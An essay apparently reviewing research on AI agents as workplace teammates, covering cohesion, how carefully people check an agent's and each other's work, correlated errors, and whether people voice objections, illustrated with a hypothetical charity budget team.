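Supporters of AI teammates have a reason to prefer calling them colleagues. In *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026), about 150 participants imagined a working day in recruiting or science with help from an AI system. Some read a description of the AI as a tool, and others read a description of it as a teammate. They then rated how they saw the AI and how much cohesion they felt.

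The assigned description barely affected how people saw the AI. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), people rated it 28 on average when it was described as a tool and 31 when it was described as a teammate, so both groups mostly saw it as a tool. The description also had no significant direct effect on cohesion.

But people who saw the AI more as a teammate reported much more cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80. Part of this correlation may come from overlap between the two questionnaire scales. The teammate scale included statements such as "The AI and I together form a social unit," and the cohesion scale included statements such as "I have a good relationship with the AI." Someone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales may measure the same thing. They also chose their hypotheses after learning that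 the descriptions had not worked as planned.

The cohesion in this study is also between a person and an AI. Participants imagined the situation alone and had no human teammates. At most, the results suggest that people who think of an AI as a teammate feel more attached to it, and that a company can't produce that feeling just by changing a few sentences in a memo.

### Cooperation with an AI in the group

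An experiment with real groups also found that labeling a player as an AI changed very little. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds of a public-goods game, which tests whether people contribute to a shared pot when they would earn more by keeping their money. Each group had three people and one bot, which the researchers described as an AI to some groups and as a person to others.

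In every round, each player got 100 tokens and decided how many to put in the pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended the round with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody contributed. But a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each one contributed, so everyone had a reason to let the others contribute.

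Average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between groups with an AI label and groups with a human label. Mutzner and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens, although they had not set that limit in advance. The true margin may be somewhat wider, because their analysis treated players in the same group as independent when those players influenced each other. Players' ratings of trust, fairness and cohesion did not differ significantly either.

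This is mild evidence against the idea that people feel less like a group as soon as they learn that one member is an AI. Every group had the same number of humans, unlike in the rescue experiment described earlier. The bot also never spoke, whereas the rescue experiment's AI talked more than anyone else on its team. If the AI did reduce belonging among those students, its behavior may have mattered more than its label.

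However, the game may have hidden some effects of the label. Players saw only the group's total contribution after each round, so they couldn't tell how much the bot had given. In some groups it contributed all 100 tokens every round and in others it contributed nothing, but this made no significant difference to how much people gave. If players barely reacted to the bot's behavior, they had little reason to react to its label. In an office, by contrast, colleagues can usually see which figures came from the agent.

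The game also involved no checking, and someone can contribute a fair share to a group and still fail to open the grant letter. But the survey afterward is relevant to the accountability wedge. Players in groups with an AI label saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, and most said they wouldn't blame it for failures. Wiles and colleagues would expect this, since people who see an AI as a tool should keep more of the responsibility for themselves.

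### Closer to the agent, less careful with its work

The experiments lead to conflicting advice. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that organizations with an AI on the team try to increase cohesion, and say it helps if people see the AI as a teammate. Wiles and colleagues warn that managers may check an agent's work less carefully when their organization treats it as an employee. Both could be right, in which case a company that gets its staff to see an agent as a teammate would also weaken oversight.

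Suppose the charity gives its agent a name, a seat in the weekly meeting and a welcome lunch. Six months later, a questionnaire shows that cohesion has risen from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. But the staff may have counted the agent as part of "our team" when they answered, so the rise could reflect fondness for the agent rather than for each other. Meanwhile, the finance officer has stopped opening the grant letters because the agent "handles those." Unless somebody also counted the errors, the change would look like a success.

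No study has yet shown this conflict directly. Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask anyone to find errors, and Wiles and colleagues did not measure cohesion. A researcher could do both by giving established teams the same agent under different labels, planting errors in its work for them to find, and asking members how close they feel to the agent and, separately, to each other.

A teammate label could also damage ties between people by making them worry about their jobs. One manager in Krass's article *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* said that putting AI on the chart is a good way to make people feel replaceable. According to Rogelberg, the AI employee group in the experiment was more worried about replacement than other participants. But in the March paper, Wiles and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect on job worries. They found a link only in their survey, where managers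 were more worried if their leadership presented AI as a teammate. Companies that present AI this way may differ in other ways that worry people, such as recent layoffs.

### A named owner for every agent

If responsibility shifts to an agent that cannot bear it, a simple remedy is to assign it to a particular person. Wiles and colleagues recommend that each agent have a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work. They also recommend minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and procedures that stop people from relying on further review instead of checking carefully themselves.

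A company can give an agent a human owner and still use the language of employment. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers don't object to naming agents or listing them on charts, as long as companies manage the effects on everyone else. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits, regular evaluation and explicit accountability, but it also recommends that humans remain responsible for oversight. A company could evaluate an agent every month, as it would a new employee, and still make the finance officer answer for every figure the agent produces.

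Nobody appears to have tested whether a named owner leads to better checking, and the results from Wiles and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work had read that it was their direct report, and they had to approve its drafts. In most organizations that would already make them responsible, yet those who were used to seeing agents on charts still assigned more of the responsibility to the AI. Adding an owner's name to the chart may therefore change little unless the owner expects to be asked to explain the AI's errors.

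*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a field trial that comes close to testing ownership. Employees at a large consulting firm can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a random half receive credit for the agents they create, through recognition, visibility and chances of promotion. The trial could show whether people put more effort into agents that affect their reputation. But credit for creating a useful agent is different from responsibility for its mistakes, and someone who expects a promotion for an agent may be reluctant to report that it gets grant dates wrong.

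Fear of blame could have the same effect. In the hospital units Edmondson studied, staff with punitive managers were less willing to discuss errors. A finance officer who loses a bonus whenever the agent makes a mistake may check the drafts more carefully but keep quiet about errors that get through. It might work better to hold owners responsible for how they check and how quickly they correct errors, rather than for every error the agent makes.

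A named owner could also lead everyone else to check less. The program manager who half-remembers the foundation's new priorities may assume that the finance officer, as the agent's owner, already knows. The owner also needs time to read the drafts and authority to change them. Heil points out that someone can check an agent's answer against a source that nobody is responsible for keeping up to date. In the budget team, the owner could compare the income sheet with last year's grant file, find that they match and approve the wrong figure.

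As a fairly cheap first test, researchers could repeat the experiment with managers whose organizations list AI agents and tell a random half of the AI employee group that they would have to explain any errors they missed. If the managers told this caught as many errors as the tool group, personal accountability would look like a workable remedy. A longer trial could then randomly assign owners to real agents and count the errors caught by owners and by their colleagues separately, since an owner's extra care may not make up for the colleagues' inattention.

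## Whether people still check the AI's work and each other's

People who expect AI teammates to weaken ties predict that colleagues will look at each other's work less, because they will have fewer reasons to discuss it. People who expect AI to strengthen teams predict the opposite, because more people can spot a wrong date once an agent has explained how grants work. Both could be partly right, because a team with an agent does three kinds of checking. In the charity's budget team, people check the agent's income sheet and each other's figures, and the agent checks the people's figures.

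How much people check the AI's work and how much they check each other's can change in different directions. If the agent reliably catches the finance officer's typing errors, the program manager may stop looking for them. That does little harm until the agent itself enters a grant wrongly and the program manager has lost the habit of looking.

### What a second checker adds

Two people catch more errors than one only if they miss different ones. If each person misses 40 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, adding the second person cuts the share of errors that get through to 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4).

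In practice, a figure that looks plausible to one person often looks plausible to the other. The correlation r measures how far their misses go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always miss the same errors). The probability that both miss an error is then

q² + r·q(1 − q).

With q = 0.4 and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. Once the first person has missed an error, the second has a 70 percent chance of missing it too, instead of 40 percent.

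Adding a second person can also make both people less careful. If q rises to 0.5 while r stays at 0.5, 37.5 percent of errors get past both of them, hardly fewer than one careful person would miss.

| Who checks | Each person misses | Correlation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful person | 40% | none | 40% |
| Two careful people, unrelated misses | 40% | 0 | 16% |
| Two careful people, related misses | 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
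| Two less careful people, related misses | 50% | 0.5 | 37.5% |

An AI teammate could raise q by making people less attentive, and r by giving them all the same account of the work. The formula also optimistically assumes that the team fixes every error that at least one person notices.

### Attention beside a machine

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. Some worked alone. Others double-checked boards that an industrial robot arm named Panda seemed to have inspected, though the researchers had scripted its results. Panda marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working with Panda found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

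The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small window over them to see anything clearly. This let the researchers record where each student looked and for how long. The two groups searched about the same area for about the same time and rated their effort equally high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with Panda kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a company can't use records of who opened a file, and for how long, to tell whether anyone really checked it.

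The evidence is thin because it rests on five defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. It is also unclear whether the students were loafing because someone shared the task, since they had spent about an hour watching Panda get everything right and had good reason to trust it. The two explanations call for different remedies. Loafing should decrease if people know that others can see how many errors each of them catches, whereas occasionally seeing the machine fail should reduce excessive trust.

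Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who later led the Procter & Gamble study, ran the best-known experiment on AI and attention. His paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version of the model, a recruiter can either follow the AI's recommendation without effort or study the résumé and be sure of the right answer. Suppose the recruiter dislikes studying a résumé as much as a 20 percent risk of being wrong. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, following it carries a 25 percent risk, so the recruiter studies the résumé and decides correctly. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the risk is only 15 percent, so the recruiter follows it and gets 15 percent of decisions wrong, which leaves the employer worse off than with the less accurate AI.

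To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from résumés whether candidates were good enough at math. The correct answers were already known from the candidates' test scores. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or, as a benchmark, nearly always. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was.

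The results support the theory less than the title suggests. Recruiters made the right decision about 72 percent of the time without AI, 75 percent with the weaker AI and 74 percent with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point score that also took recruiters' confidence into account, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

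The clearest difference was in how long recruiters spent on each résumé. Those without AI spent about 20 seconds. Those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds more, while those with the better AI spent about one second less, a difference that could easily be chance. So the experiment shows that people work harder when they know their AI is mediocre, but not that a good AI makes them work less than they would on their own.

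Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85 percent by itself, so the recruiters who used it would have done better never to overrule it. This is awkward for anyone who wants people to pay attention. Collins also notes that the two AI groups read different descriptions as well as different percentages (the researchers were "very pleased" with one AI's past results and "pleased" with the other's), and expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate.

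So oversight takes more than effort. It also helps when the person has information the AI lacks, such as the program manager's rumor about the foundation. A recruiter guessing at math ability from a short résumé probably had no such information.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Newer studies measure more directly what happens when an AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online, both making decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more errors than people who saw none, whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Tutors did not do significantly better than the others without AI. They were better at resisting bad suggestions, but this advantage was no longer detectable when the AI supplied only written reasoning. Fluent explanations may therefore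 be a particular problem for experts.

Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally outperformed both the assistant and unassisted reviewers. For each legal requirement, they accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost this way. Perhaps they did better than Dell'Acqua's recruiters because they could check each recommendation against documents in the case file, while the recruiters couldn't judge someone's math ability from a résumé.

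Question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) were also hard to mislead. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to an incorrect AI answer only 1.7 percent of the time. They failed to follow correct advice 3.9 percent of the time, so they were slightly more often too cautious than too trusting. Teams that were good at the questions were not necessarily good at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

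These figures changed a lot when AIs agreed with each other or with the team. When several AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10 percent of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. An agent that shares a team's mistake can therefore do more harm than one that says nothing, because its agreement looks like independent confirmation. If the program manager also assumed that the foundation would renew the grant, seeing the same assumption in the agent's income sheet would make the mistake harder to correct.

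People in these studies still seem to check the AI's work. They catch many of its errors, and in some tasks most of them, but they also accept some errors that they would have avoided without its advice. How many they accept probably depends on the task and on what evidence they can consult. It probably also depends on what the company calls the AI, as Wiles and colleagues found among managers used to seeing AI agents on organizational charts.

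### Two people watching the same machine

A company that worries that one checker will be inattentive might add a second. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this approach in a flight simulation and published the result in 2000. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account and also describes an earlier experiment on the same task. Students kept an aircraft on target while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it missed some and occasionally gave a wrong instruction. Students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

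In the earlier experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18. Everyone could see the gauges, so those with the aid had evidently learned to wait for an announcement.

The later experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, all using the aid. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

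Two people checking independently should have done much better. Missing 1.85 of six events is a miss rate of about 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 events. An experiment of this size should have detected that improvement, though it could have missed a smaller one. But the co-pilot was not a full second checker, because co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems and only the pilot could press the buttons. When a gauge entered the red zone, a co-pilot who noticed had at most ten seconds to tell the pilot.

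Students who were taught that people tend to rely too much on automation followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events students missed. It seems easier to teach people to doubt what a machine tells them than to notice what it leaves out. In the budget team, people can see the agent's $60,000 figure and question it, but nothing on the income sheet shows that the grant ends in June.

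Second checkers do better when they work separately. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 images for a rare letter E hidden in visual noise, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. In the first experiment, the two members of each pair inspected the same images without seeing each other's results. Together they found 71 percent of the letters, compared with 40 percent for people who worked alone. Two people each finding 40 percent independently would together find about 64 percent, so knowing that someone else was doing the same job did not make the pairs careless.

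In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from an excellent colleague. They spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors. In the last quarter the marks disappeared, as if the colleague had become tired, and the second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine letters on average. People working alone found 3.21, so searching for less time did not clearly reduce how many letters the second inspectors found. But the experiment may understate the danger, because the second inspectors could have realized something was wrong when they saw 80 images without a single mark. In real work, a colleague or an agent is more likely to miss one thing while getting many others right.

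Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found less encouraging results when people monitored automation together. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, members of pairs checked so much less than people working alone that the pairs did not check significantly more of the automation's decisions in total.

### Why groups can follow an AI more than individuals do

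Discussion might protect a team from bad advice, since one member can object when another accepts it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* with 326 people recruited online. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used. Some participants decided alone, while others had to reach a consensus in a group chat.

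Groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups and individuals. When groups overruled a wrong prediction, they were more confident in that decision than individuals were, so discussion had some value once a group began to doubt the algorithm.

In the chat logs, people often used the algorithm's prediction as the starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed, which may explain why groups followed it. Breaking ties this way is convenient but bad for oversight. If the program manager thinks the income figure is too high and the finance officer thinks it is fine, their disagreement is the best available sign that someone should open the grant letter. If they settle it by asking the agent, the agent in effect approves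 its own work.

Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on the algorithm less, but their decisions were no more accurate. Relying on it less helps only if people reject the recommendations that are wrong. The members of these groups were also strangers, so the experiment can't show whether colleagues with strong ties would argue longer before turning to the AI or agree with each other sooner.

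### When colleagues miss the same errors

The most direct evidence that AI can change how much people's errors overlap comes from medical training. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices at a Chinese hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The researchers measured accuracy and how often different people made the same mistakes.

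Novices who had an AI's help during training became more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But they shared more errors than novices who had the AI only while making diagnoses. A hospital that tested each doctor separately would see only the improvement. As an invented example, suppose that training with AI lowers each doctor's chance of missing a tumor from 40 to 35 percent but raises the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5. The chance that two doctors both miss it then rises from 16 percent to about 24 percent, even though each is more accurate alone.

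In the second experiment, by contrast, novices who used the AI during an early round of diagnoses did better and had fewer errors in common in a later round without it. So AI does not always make people's mistakes more alike, and the timing of its help seems to matter. However, the novices worked individually and the AI only made predictions about scans, whereas an AI teammate that joins the conversation can also influence people in other ways.

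Riedl and colleagues studied one of those ways, the spread of an AI's language and focus among people. In their first experiment, described earlier, participants carried chatbot wording over into interviews, using about one extra such word in every five remarks. The effect remained when the researchers left out remarks that mentioned the AI.

Their second experiment, in which teams solved a puzzle with hints from a voice assistant, shows more about attention. After the assistant used a term for a central part of the puzzle, the team's use of that term rose by about 6 percentage points, or 15 points if the assistant was helpful and sounded human. Teams also talked significantly more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned (an effect of 0.35 in the statistical model). This happened even though 77 percent of participants didn't consider the assistant part of the team and most teams didn't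 trust it much.

Every team in this experiment had an AI, so there was no AI-free group for comparison. The results on language and attention are still fairly convincing, because the researchers could compare each team before and after a message, and the parts of the puzzle the assistant mentioned with the parts it didn't. For shared mental models and cohesion, they could only compare one kind of assistant with another. Members agreed about strategy to a similar degree with both helpful assistants. Among the unhelpful ones, agreement was lower with the human voice and higher with the robotic voice. Teams with the unhelpful human voice also rarely said "we," a sign of weak cohesion. But nobody knows how much teams without an assistant would have agreed or how often they would have said "we."

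The figures for mental models need checking too. The March 2026 version of the paper reports an F-statistic of 5.5 with a p-value of 0.041, but with those sample sizes an F of 5.5 should give a p-value of about 0.002. The test also seems to treat the 69 participants as independent, although they influenced each other within their 20 teams.

Riedl and colleagues did not count how many errors people caught, so the link to checking is an inference. They point out that shared expectations make coordination easier but can also narrow the range of ideas. The same applies to checking a budget. Suppose a budget has 20 lines, one of which contains an error, and two people each have time to examine ten. Anyone who examines the line with the error will notice it.

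- If each person picks ten lines at random, there is a 25 percent chance that neither examines the wrong one.
- If the agent's summary draws both people to the same ten lines, and the error is as likely to be in any line as in any other, the chance rises to 50 percent.
- If they use the agent's summary to divide the budget between them, the chance falls to zero.

Each person misses the error half the time in all three cases, so the difference in results comes entirely from the correlation between their misses, which is 0 in the first case, 1 in the second and −1 in the third. A shared understanding of the work therefore helps a team decide who checks what, but it is harmful when everyone relies on it to judge what is worth checking. A norm of criticism could help by giving each person a reason to check what the others haven't.

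### When the AI checks the people

Supporters of AI teammates can accept all of this and still argue that an agent catches more errors than people miss by paying less attention. Some of the evidence above supports them. Panda missed five of the 96 defects on the circuit boards, and the students working with it found 3.3 of those on average. If they left its correct marks in place, fewer than 2 percent of defects got through, compared with about 20 percent for students working alone. In the earlier flight simulation, students with the aid missed many of the unannounced events but still responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, compared with 84 for students without it. The AI assistant for court judgments also brought a net gain.

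But the benefit is uneven, because an agent that checks people's work doesn't provide an independent check on its own work. Suppose two people make 40 errors a month and miss 28 percent of them when they check, so about 11 get through. An agent then takes on half the work, so the people make 20 errors between them and the agent makes 20. The people become less careful and miss 37.5 percent of all errors, but the agent also checks their half and catches 80 percent of what they miss. Only 1.5 of the people's errors get through, along with 7.5 of the agent's. The total falls from about 11 to 9, but five out of every six remaining errors are the agent's.

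The gain disappears if people miss more than about half of the agent's errors. It could also disappear if the agent's errors are more serious than the ones it catches, for example if it catches ten typing errors in the postage budget but makes one mistake about a grant that runs out in June.

A second AI could check the first one's work without getting bored. But two AIs may make the same mistake, and the question-answering teams were much easier to mislead when AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A second AI, like a second person, helps to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one misses.

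Corrections from an agent may also leave colleagues knowing less about each other. The finance officer might find it less embarrassing to hear about a mistake from an agent than from the program manager. But the program manager would then not learn that the finance officer tends to overlook end dates, and people need to know such things to monitor one another well.

### Planting errors in everyone's work

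None of these studies compared how closely colleagues check each other's work with and without an AI teammate. An experiment that did so would use pairs of people who already work together, with the number of people held at two so that group size couldn't explain the result. Some pairs would work without an agent, and others would have an agent that shares the work. In half of the pairs with an agent, it would also check the people's work.

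Researchers would plant errors in each person's work and in the agent's. Pairs without an agent would receive the agent's documents, with the same errors, presented as files from another department. Each person would use a private button to flag anything that looked wrong before discussing the work. Researchers would use the flags to measure how often each person misses an error and how much the two people's misses overlap, separately for colleagues' errors and the agent's. They would then check the final documents to see which errors the team fixed.

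Roughly 30 to 35 teams per condition, with 12 planted errors per team, should be enough under reasonable assumptions to distinguish a pair that misses 16 percent of errors from one that misses 28 percent, with the customary 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. About 180 planted errors per condition would be enough if the errors were independent, but errors within the same team are not independent, so the experiment needs more.

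If people with an agent individually missed more errors, the remedy would have to improve their attention, perhaps by occasionally letting them see the agent fail. If they individually missed no more errors but missed the same ones, a company could have them read the documents separately before seeing the agent's summary. Researchers should also measure cohesion before and after. If cohesion fell but both people kept catching each other's errors and the agent's, the fear that weaker ties would reduce checking would be wrong.

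## Whether people still speak up when they see an error

The program manager in the charity's budget team noticed that the income looked high and said nothing. Reading the sheet more carefully might have made the manager certain, but somebody would still have had to raise the problem. Researchers who only count the errors left in finished work can't tell whether nobody noticed a wrong figure or somebody doubted it and kept quiet.

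An AI teammate could have separate effects on whether people notice an error and whether they speak up about it. People might read an agent's work as carefully as a colleague's and still be slower to question it, or they might find it easier to object after the agent has objected.

### What people risk by objecting

Someone who questions a colleague's figure may embarrass the colleague and strain the relationship. If the figure is right, the objector has also wasted time and looked careless. The risk is greater when the colleague has a say in the objector's pay or promotion.

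Objecting to an agent should be easier than objecting to a person, because an agent has no feelings to hurt and won't hold a grudge. But people also keep quiet when they assume others are more likely to be right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AIs, calls this informational conformity and distinguishes it from normative conformity, in which people go along with others to avoid social consequences. With an agent, informational conformity is probably the bigger problem.

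The problem may also get worse as agents improve. Suppose the program manager feels uneasy about 80 percent of the agent's wrong figures and 10 percent of its correct ones. If 5 percent of the figures are wrong, about 30 percent of the manager's doubts are justified. If only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to about 7 percent, and a manager who voiced every doubt would be wrong about 12 times for each time they were right. Most people would stop speaking up well before then, even if nobody criticized them for asking.

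Objecting to a colleague who relied on an agent is more complicated. If the finance officer has approved the agent's income sheet, pointing out the wrong date implies that the officer didn't check it, which may embarrass the officer more than an ordinary mistake would. But they can also blame the agent, which lets the officer accept the correction without losing face. That excuse is weaker if the officer is the agent's named owner. Researchers don't seem to have compared how often people object in these three situations.

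### Supportive and contrarian AI teammates

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Lixiang Yan and colleagues, reports an experiment on how an AI's manner affects psychological safety. It involved 905 people, recruited online, in 572 groups of three, some all human and others with one or two AI members. Each person did a task alone, discussed it with the group by text for ten minutes and then did it alone again. The task was to rank items by their value for surviving in extreme cold, to decide what a self-driving car should do when it can't save everyone, or to invent a movie plot.

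Supportive AIs encouraged people and looked for consensus, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and argued for other views. All members, human and AI, appeared under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob, and the researchers did not tell anyone that a teammate might be an AI.

Afterward, participants filled in Edmondson's psychological safety questionnaire, and two raters who didn't know which groups included AIs scored the quality of the discussions. The table shows the main differences from all-human groups, in standard deviations.

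| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two people and a supportive AI | no significant change | +0.59 |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| One person and two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | no significant change |

These are large effects for a ten-minute chat, but people with a contrarian AI didn't feel unsafe. In the movie-plot task, the median safety score was about 5 out of 7 with one contrarian AI and 5.7 with supportive AIs. The comparison between the two kinds of AI is more reliable than the comparison with all-human groups, because those groups had more people in them.

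The figures in the table may describe only one of the three tasks. In the kind of statistical model that Yan and colleagues used, such figures normally give the effect in a single reference task. The degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data an estimate rests on, would also be consistent with an estimate based on about a third of the groups. In a separate analysis that combined the tasks, people still felt less safe with contrarian AIs than with supportive ones, by roughly 0.65 standard deviations.

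Participants were barely better than chance at telling which teammates were AIs. They correctly identified 31 percent of the AIs but also mistook 28 percent of the humans for AIs. Most people who met a contrarian AI therefore either thought a person was disagreeing with them or weren't sure.

This limits what the experiment can show about workplaces, where AI agents are usually labeled. People who know that a critic is software may take the criticism less personally, which would protect their sense of safety, but they may also take it less seriously. Contrarian AIs lowered people's sense of safety even after the researchers adjusted for how well each person had spotted the AIs, but guessing that Stuart might be an AI is different from hearing it from a manager. The result applies more directly to colleagues who send AI-written messages under their own names.

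### Feeling safe and raising objections

Yan and colleagues did not count objections, and people can feel safe in a group where nobody has anything critical to say. In a group with a contrarian AI, the humans might follow its example and object too, or they might keep their doubts to themselves to avoid adding to the tension. Either response would be compatible with the lower safety scores.

The contrarian AIs may have helped. In the survival task, people who discussed the ranking with one contrarian AI and another person improved about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. But people with two supportive AIs also improved more, by about 0.62, so disagreement may not explain the gain. The survival exercise is well known, so the AIs may have known better answers.

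### Allies

The best-known evidence on what helps people speak up comes from the experiments in Asch (1955), *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a given line. The answer was obvious, but the others in the room were actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which reviews this research, participants went along with the actors in about 32 percent of those trials. When one actor gave the right answer, that fell to about 5.5 percent. Participants with an ally were still heavily outnumbered, so the majority's unanimity had mattered most.

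Conformity rates vary with time and place. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a British replication from 1980 that found almost no conformity. Even in the original experiments, about a quarter of participants never conformed.

Asch also tested whether the ally helped by being right or just by disagreeing. Participants still became more independent when a lone dissenter gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. An AI that challenged the charity's budget for a bad reason could therefore make it easier for the program manager to raise a valid objection.

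Themantic Education's *Key Study* notes that participants also reported feeling close to their ally. Speaking up together may therefore bring two people closer while weakening a group's false agreement. But close ties can also add to the pressure to conform. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of the experiment in which people publicly conformed 58 percent of the time when the majority belonged to their own group, but only 8 percent when it belonged to another. If colleagues regard an agent as an outsider, its opinion may put less pressure on them, but its support may also help a dissenter less.

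### Assigned and sincere dissenters

One way to provide an ally is to ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the group favors. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that this improves a group's thinking less than sincere dissent does. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites Nemeth's 2001 work among the evidence that assigned advocates lack authenticity and may endanger their own standing in the group.

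An AI instructed to disagree has no standing to lose, but it shares the trait of an assigned advocate that matters most to listeners, who know it would have objected to any decision they made. Suppose 5 percent of the figures in a budget are wrong. If the AI challenges every figure, its challenges don't help identify the wrong ones. If it challenges 60 percent of the wrong figures and 10 percent of the right ones, a challenged figure has about a 24 percent chance of being wrong, up from 5 percent.

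An agent that objects only when its own check finds a problem is therefore closer to a sincere dissenter, whether or not software can be sincere. Its best role might depend on the aim. If the program manager already has a doubt but is reluctant to dissent alone, almost any dissent may help. If nobody has noticed the wrong date, the team needs an objection backed by some evidence.

### An AI as devil's advocate

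Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested AI devil's advocates in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, using a task like the one in their COMPAS experiment, where groups had followed an algorithm more than individuals did. In 120 groups, 350 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They made their own predictions, saw one from an algorithm called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. Most groups included a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5, which challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority view. It either posted a few questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

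Only the version that kept arguing against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or very roughly 6 percentage points. This was one of four such comparisons, and it only just reached significance.

No version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, the kind of error an advocate would ideally prevent. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few prior crimes, and it was right about only 37.5 percent of such defendants in the experiment. The advocate didn't reliably help with these defendants either. Chiang and colleagues point out that it had RiskComp's predictions but no information about the training data, so it couldn't tell groups which predictions to doubt.

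The AI's arguments against the majority did little. The researchers suggest that the AI, like Nemeth's assigned advocates, may have struggled to argue convincingly for the minority view, or that it may have lowered people's confidence. Groups also lost patience with its repetition, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." GPT-3.5 was a weak model by late 2026 standards, so a current one might argue better, though it would still be arguing a view it was assigned.

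Participants who worked with the most successful version of the advocate made more accurate decisions, but they rated the usefulness of their human teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. They also rated their own performance lower than participants in any other condition rated theirs. The AI criticized an algorithm, and this seems to have had the harmful side effect of making people value each other's contributions less.

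### Passing a doubt through the AI

Unequal power makes speaking up harder, and few experiments with AI include it. For *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior." The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group chose a team leader and a contractor. The instructions steered seniors toward safe options and juniors toward bold ones, so the junior usually started out alone in their preference.

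Every group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that everyone knew about. In half the groups, the AI posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so the junior could disagree without them suspecting a person was behind it.

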